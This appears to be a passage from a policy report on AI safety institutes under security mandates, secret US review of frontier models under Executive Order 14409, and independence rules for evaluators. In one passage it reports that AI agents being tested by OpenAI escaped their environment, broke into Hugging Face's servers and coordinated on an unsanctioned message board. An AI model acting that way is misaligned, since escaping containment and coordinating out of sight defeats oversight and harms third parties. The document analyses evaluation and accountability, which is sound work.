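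Preventing catastrophic misuse was always part of AI safety, so an institute with a security mandate can still do useful safety work. If the work had become useless, money and survival would not justify the mandate. Security agencies also know things that academic researchers don't, such as how real attackers choose their targets. If the new British team on loss of control gets this knowledge, the security mandate will have improved research on a problem that has little to do with enemies.

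It is less clear that the mandate caused the growth. AI became much more capable in 2025 and 2026, and governments might have spent more on any institute that understood it, whatever its name. Treating advanced models as a matter of national security can also reduce access, because it gives a government a reason to keep them from other countries' testers, including those of its allies. The dispute of September 2026 was short, but for 17 days the institute could not count on seeing models before release, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as central to its current operating model.

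A security mandate also attracts support for only part of an institute's mission. A minister can defend spending on countering terrorists and hackers more easily than research into whether the police should use a particular model. An institute that survives by stressing security threats will have trouble winning support for that kind of research. On the evidence so far, the British institute kept the most important subject that security officials might have neglected, but lost one that the government found politically inconvenient. The American center kept its work on misuse, but its new instructions don't clearly include loss of control.

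### Nobody else to turn to

A private organization that falls out with a defense client can refuse the contract, live on its reserves, ask donors for help or go to court. Britain's institute can do none of these. It is legally part of the Cabinet Office, so it cannot sue the government or keep its own savings. Kyle "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any source. The instruction was sensible, but another minister could just as easily tell it to stop. Even an FFRDC has a sponsoring agreement that states its purpose, and the Turing Institute has trustees who owe their duty to the charity.

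The same people also hold posts on both sides. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer while she advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce drives the government's AI strategy and is supposed to help AI benefit growth and public services. Leung's posts have an advantage, because she can take a warning directly to the people who need it. But shared posts can make it unclear who is responsible for findings, as they did at IDA, and that would matter most if a finding threatened the taskforce's plans.

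Parliament could provide a second line of accountability, as Congress did for JASON, but so far its oversight has been weak. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked to meet the institute almost two months earlier and had only just received confirmation. The delay followed the reorganization in July and may have been innocent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) defines accountability as requiring an outside body that can see what an institution does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. By that definition, the committee is still at the first step.

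The institute also depends on the AI companies, which supply the models. Neither they nor the government have much reason to defend inconvenient research, because the government wants growth and security and the companies want to release their products. The institute may therefore not get the stability that Guston thought an organization could gain from answering to two sides. It may have to keep adjusting to both, as the Dutch environmental agency did when its political surroundings changed. Its staff are probably its best protection at present. They could earn more in industry, so they can afford to resign, and the government would find it hard to replace them.

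A law would be more dependable. Britain already protects its official economic forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, with a statute that requires it to be impartial and ministers to get a parliamentary committee's consent before appointing or dismissing its chair. A similar law could state the AI institute's purpose, including its work on loss of control and on harm from the government's own use of AI, and require it to send Parliament an unclassified summary of its findings each year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute would need legislation anyway to compel companies to share their models, so one act could do both. Ministers could still change the purpose later, but they would have to win a vote in Parliament rather than just announce the change in a speech, as they did in Munich.

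## Testing AI models for security agencies under secrecy

People rely on an evaluator because they cannot test a model themselves, so they need some way to judge the evaluator's work. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the two evaluators used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how some 1,200 AI agents, about 700 of which joined the attack, had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. They published their analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, so readers could compare the two.

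A security agency would have good reasons to keep its tests of AI models secret. Publishing them could show attackers which weaknesses the government knows about, and developers who know the test questions can train a model to pass. Outsiders then have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, but secrecy also hides most of the track record that reputation should be based on.

### Judging an evaluator by its results

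Secrecy can hide strong evidence that an evaluator is lenient. Suppose a strict evaluator finds a serious problem in 20 percent of the models it tests, and a lenient one in 5 percent. Outsiders consider an evaluator equally likely to be either kind. The evaluator then clears 20 models in a row. The probability of this is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, for a strict evaluator and 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, for a lenient one. Anyone who saw all 20 results would therefore strongly suspect leniency.

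| What outsiders see (hypothetical) | Chance that the evaluator is lenient |
|---|---|
| No results | 50 percent |
| Three favorable results, picked at random | 63 percent |
| Three favorable results, picked by the agency | About 50 percent |
| All 20 results, all favorable | 97 percent |

If an agency releases three favorable results out of 20, outsiders learn almost nothing about how strict the evaluator is, because even a strict evaluator would nearly always have three favorable results. The evaluator could instead publish a yearly count of the models it tested and the number in which it found a serious problem. Outsiders would learn as much from these totals as from the 20 separate results, and no technical details would be revealed. They would still need to interpret the totals carefully, since nobody knows how often a strict evaluator should find serious problems, and an agency could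 send the evaluator only easy cases.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, the day CAIS announced the Frontier Security Institute (FSI). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a process for reviewing the most capable models before release (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Two months before the order, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

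The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA first develop a classified benchmark to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. They must consult NIST, which houses the American AI institute, but NIST does not decide. The NSA's director consults other officials, then determines whether a model reaches the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model." The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

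A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners." The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early to use it to protect critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

The order rules out any mandatory license, so a developer can decline to hand over its model. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that the developer still cannot refuse the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result.

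The order does not expressly state what the 30 days are for, according to Just Security, but press coverage suggests that officials would use them to find and fix vulnerabilities. The NSA could also use the models to break into foreign computer systems, which is part of its work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. It also describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA may therefore want to use the same models that it judges with a test it helps write.

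The benchmark also leaves out much of what AI safety organizations study. A model that deceived its testers or helped someone make a pathogen could stay below the threshold if it was poor at hacking. An organization that built its testing program around this benchmark would do useful work on misuse, but its research could narrow to the dangers that interest the NSA.

### What the government has published

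The voluntary part of the order soon began to look less voluntary, because the government's treatment of Anthropic gave other developers an obvious reason to volunteer. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models and gave the company ninety minutes to comply, which led to a worldwide suspension of access. The department lifted the controls on June 30. In between, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need the government's approval in practice, although it accepts that the action against Anthropic's model may have been legitimate.

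On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework but would not publish it. An official said it was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Some AI companies had seen it. Open-source developers were largely left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) disclosed one of its terms, reporting that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. In late August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA wanted access to "all" models but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

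Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued on September 1. It asked for the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for choosing partners, but not for the classified benchmarks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government quickly released 132 pages with nearly all the substance blacked out. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear who had access to it. The government has not named any outside evaluator that takes part in the reviews.

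The NSA publishes advice on AI when it chooses to. In October 2026, it and NIST's center, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, issued public guidance on preparing for incidents involving very advanced AI (NSA, 2026). There is a good case for hiding the questions in a hacking test, but a much weaker one for hiding who takes part and on what terms.

The order could also give the government influence over evaluators that take no defense money. Evaluators need access to a model before release to give timely warnings. If the government helps decide who gets early access, it could leave out an evaluator that had criticized a security agency, and without published criteria the evaluator could not prove why. No such case is known, but Britain's institute temporarily lost its early access in September at the White House's request.

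### Federal research centers as assessors

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan Liu, says the NSA should not both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. Designating a harmless model would delay its developer for no benefit, while missing a dangerous one could let it reach the public without the necessary safeguards.

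The memo proposes that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) do the testing. It names four candidates, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The agencies would still write the classified benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would order a test from one of the centers, and the developer would give that center access directly. The center would test the model in an isolated environment and keep full logs. It would send its sponsor a classified report on whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or produced an undetermined result. The NSA's director would make the final decision.

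The government already buys cloud computing in a similar way. Accredited assessors examine a provider's security and write a report. An agency official then decides whether to accept the risk.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the centers would need $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, each evaluation would cost roughly $700,000 to $3.3 million after the first year. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Pentagon buy from its centers each year. These rough estimates suggest that cost is not the main obstacle.

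The centers have cleared staff and secure computers, which most AI safety organizations lack, and they don't compete with the developers. Their written reports may matter even more, because if the NSA's director overruled a center, an inspector general or a congressional committee could later compare the decision with the center's findings and logs. If the NSA does its own testing, an official can settle a disagreement before anyone writes it down.

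The centers depend on the government for money, not on developers. Agencies that the order put in charge sponsor all four, and IDA's mathematicians were already working for the NSA in the 1960s. The memo acknowledges that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be better than letting the NSA check its own work. That is fair, but the proposal would improve the tests' accuracy more than the testers' independence.

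A center could face pressure toward either finding. The NSA can ask for 30 days' access to a designated model, so an agency that wants access to every model would benefit from a finding that a model exceeds the threshold. An agency that had already decided to use a model might prefer a reassuring report, as the Pentagon needed one from IDA on the F-22. A center that depended on both agencies might find it safest to answer "undetermined".

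A different sponsor would help somewhat. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department to evaluate models and develop standards. The Pentagon would not fund it, so the NSA would have less influence over it. But the Commerce Department would also be a difficult client, because it imposed the export controls on Anthropic and wants American companies to succeed abroad.

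### Criteria for trusted partners

The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after taking public comments. A partner would need a specific use for the model in protecting critical infrastructure, and enough security to prevent others from accessing the model. The public benefit would have to match the partner's commercial advantage, and the partner would have to log how it used the model. A business relationship with the developer would not disqualify a company, but could not be the reason for choosing that company.

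CISA's earlier partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, supports the case for published rules. It began in 2021 with mostly large companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and never published clear criteria for joining. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to be more open about membership.

A small utility could cite published criteria if officials favored a larger company. The criteria might not help an AI safety evaluator, because the draft requires significant contributions to a critical infrastructure sector. NIST would need a separate category for organizations that want early access to test the model. Otherwise, even an evaluator that met the highest standards of independence might not get access until the model was in use.

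### Independence rules for evaluators

Researchers and evaluators have proposed several sets of rules to keep evaluators independent, mostly with AI companies in mind. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for "mandatory disclosure of financial relationships" and for standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want "cooling-off periods" for people who move between industry and auditing. Their summary of these principles does not cap the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client or set the length of the cooling-off periods. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, so some of the people proposing the rules would have to follow them.

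AEF-1, a standard published in 2025, covers the conditions of a particular test. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard calls for evaluators to have at least the freedom to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. An agency that gave evaluators two days to ask a fixed list of questions would fail this standard even if it didn't interfere with their report.

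*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter rule on shares in the evaluated company from Conrad Stosz and other contributors to AEF-1. Anyone who holds direct equity in the company, or has an immediate family member who does, should stay out of the evaluation. The rule has no minimum amount, so it would cover even a holding as small as Dennis Blair's interest in the F-22.

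Kalkar and colleagues add that an evaluator should not sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates. They compare this with the American law, passed in response to scandals like Enron's, that barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. They also want to stop companies from choosing their evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. Under the proposal, AI companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would select and pay the evaluators. The proposal would reserve part of the fund for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

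Some of these ideas are now in state law. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to be audited yearly by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for an official designation based partly on independence, but it does not require developers to use designated evaluators.

Current practice leaves the companies with more control than these rules would. METR and Redwood Research could publish their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but they were involved at OpenAI's invitation. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. According to Kalkar and colleagues, tensions have already appeared over publishing embedded evaluators' findings.

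### Applying the rules to a defense client

These rules assume that the most likely source of bias in an evaluator is a company that wants to release its model. When a defense agency orders the test, it may be the buyer, the future user and the owner of the secrets, so the rules need changing.

| Rule for work with AI companies | Difficulty with a defense client |
|---|---|
| Disclose financial relationships | The contract itself may be secret |
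| Stay out if you own shares | Nobody owns shares in an agency, but staff may own shares in its suppliers or hope to work there |
| Wait before moving between client and evaluator | Many people with clearances come from the agencies, so a long wait leaves few candidates |
| Sell no advice to a client you evaluate | The agency may want the same experts to help it buy and test a system |
| Let a common fund choose and pay the evaluator | There may be only one agency paying into it |

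An evaluator with a secret contract could still publish the share of its income that comes from all security agencies combined. If that figure is also classified, donors should ask whether they could still trust the evaluator if it took the contract. A sensible compromise on the cooling-off rule would let a former official join the evaluator at once but bar them from working on evaluations for their old office for a year or two.

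The rule on advice would affect FSI because it plans to offer both evaluation and advice. Under a strict version, FSI could advise an agency or evaluate models for it, but not both. A looser version would stop FSI only from evaluating a system it had helped the agency buy. The looser version is more practical for a small institute, but FSI would still be tempted to please an agency that also buys its advice.

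A common fund would need a different source of money. Congress could give the testing budget to an inspector general, who would choose the evaluator and pay it regardless of the result. The agency could no longer reward a favorable report with another contract, though it could still hinder the work by withholding data.

Adan and colleagues are mainly concerned with control over data and equipment. They define independence as freedom from undue influence by the developer or by whoever supplies the evaluator's infrastructure. They examined 12 evaluation projects in Africa and three joint tests by national AI institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, data, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. In one of the joint tests, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record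 that it ran any models.

The study is small and isn't about defense, but a classified test can divide the work in much the same way. An AI safety organization might write every question but still work in the agency's secure rooms, on its computers, and with clearances the agency can withdraw. Adan and colleagues ask whether evaluators can choose their targets without the provider's approval, publish freely, keep testing as new models appear, and look for failures without risking their access. For most classified work, the answer to all four would probably be no unless the contract said otherwise, even if the evaluator were entirely independent of the AI companies.

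### Making secret work easier to check

An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping as much of its work as possible outside the classified system. It could develop its methods on public models, using its own computers, and publish the results. Only work involving secret data or a particular military use would take place inside the agency. Other researchers could then check whether the methods worked, even if they never saw the classified results. This would also protect the organization's research, because staff could keep using the methods after the contract ended.

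The agency could publish its rules without publishing its test questions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but adding a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether the review covers them. If the threshold changed whenever an agency wanted access to a particular model, outsiders could at least see the change.

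The results could also go to different readers in different forms. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, combined findings without names to policymakers and standards bodies, and a short statement to the public. The statement would specify what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. In defense work, the agency would probably classify some of this. The agency would find it harder to object to publishing the yearly total of models tested and serious problems found, especially if the evaluator had negotiated this before signing the contract.

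Reviewers from outside the project who hold security clearances could check work the public cannot see. They could repeat a sample of the tests and read the original logs, including for evaluations that found nothing wrong. These reviews should start before an agency acts on the findings, since RAND's review of Gouré's Viet Cong study came too late. But the agency controls the clearances, and people who hold them may know each other and share assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite a similar concern that AI evaluators often move in the same circles as staff at the companies they test. Congress's auditor, GAO, could choose the reviewers so that neither the agency nor the evaluator does.

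Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to report to Congress on the reviews. Some proposed laws would fill part of this gap. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it received a report of a serious incident. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits of frontier models. But if an agency ignored an evaluator's warning and no accident followed, neither would necessarily reveal it.

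A narrower duty might work better. The NSA's director, or any official fielding a model, would have to send the cleared committees any assessor's conclusion they departed from, with their reasons for rejecting it, within 30 days. Members could not make the contents public, but they could withhold funding, as Congress did for nuclear weapons programs until JASON had reviewed them. Officials who usually followed the assessors' advice would rarely have to report. The committees should also get a count of undetermined results, since an assessor could use that category to avoid a dispute with its sponsor.
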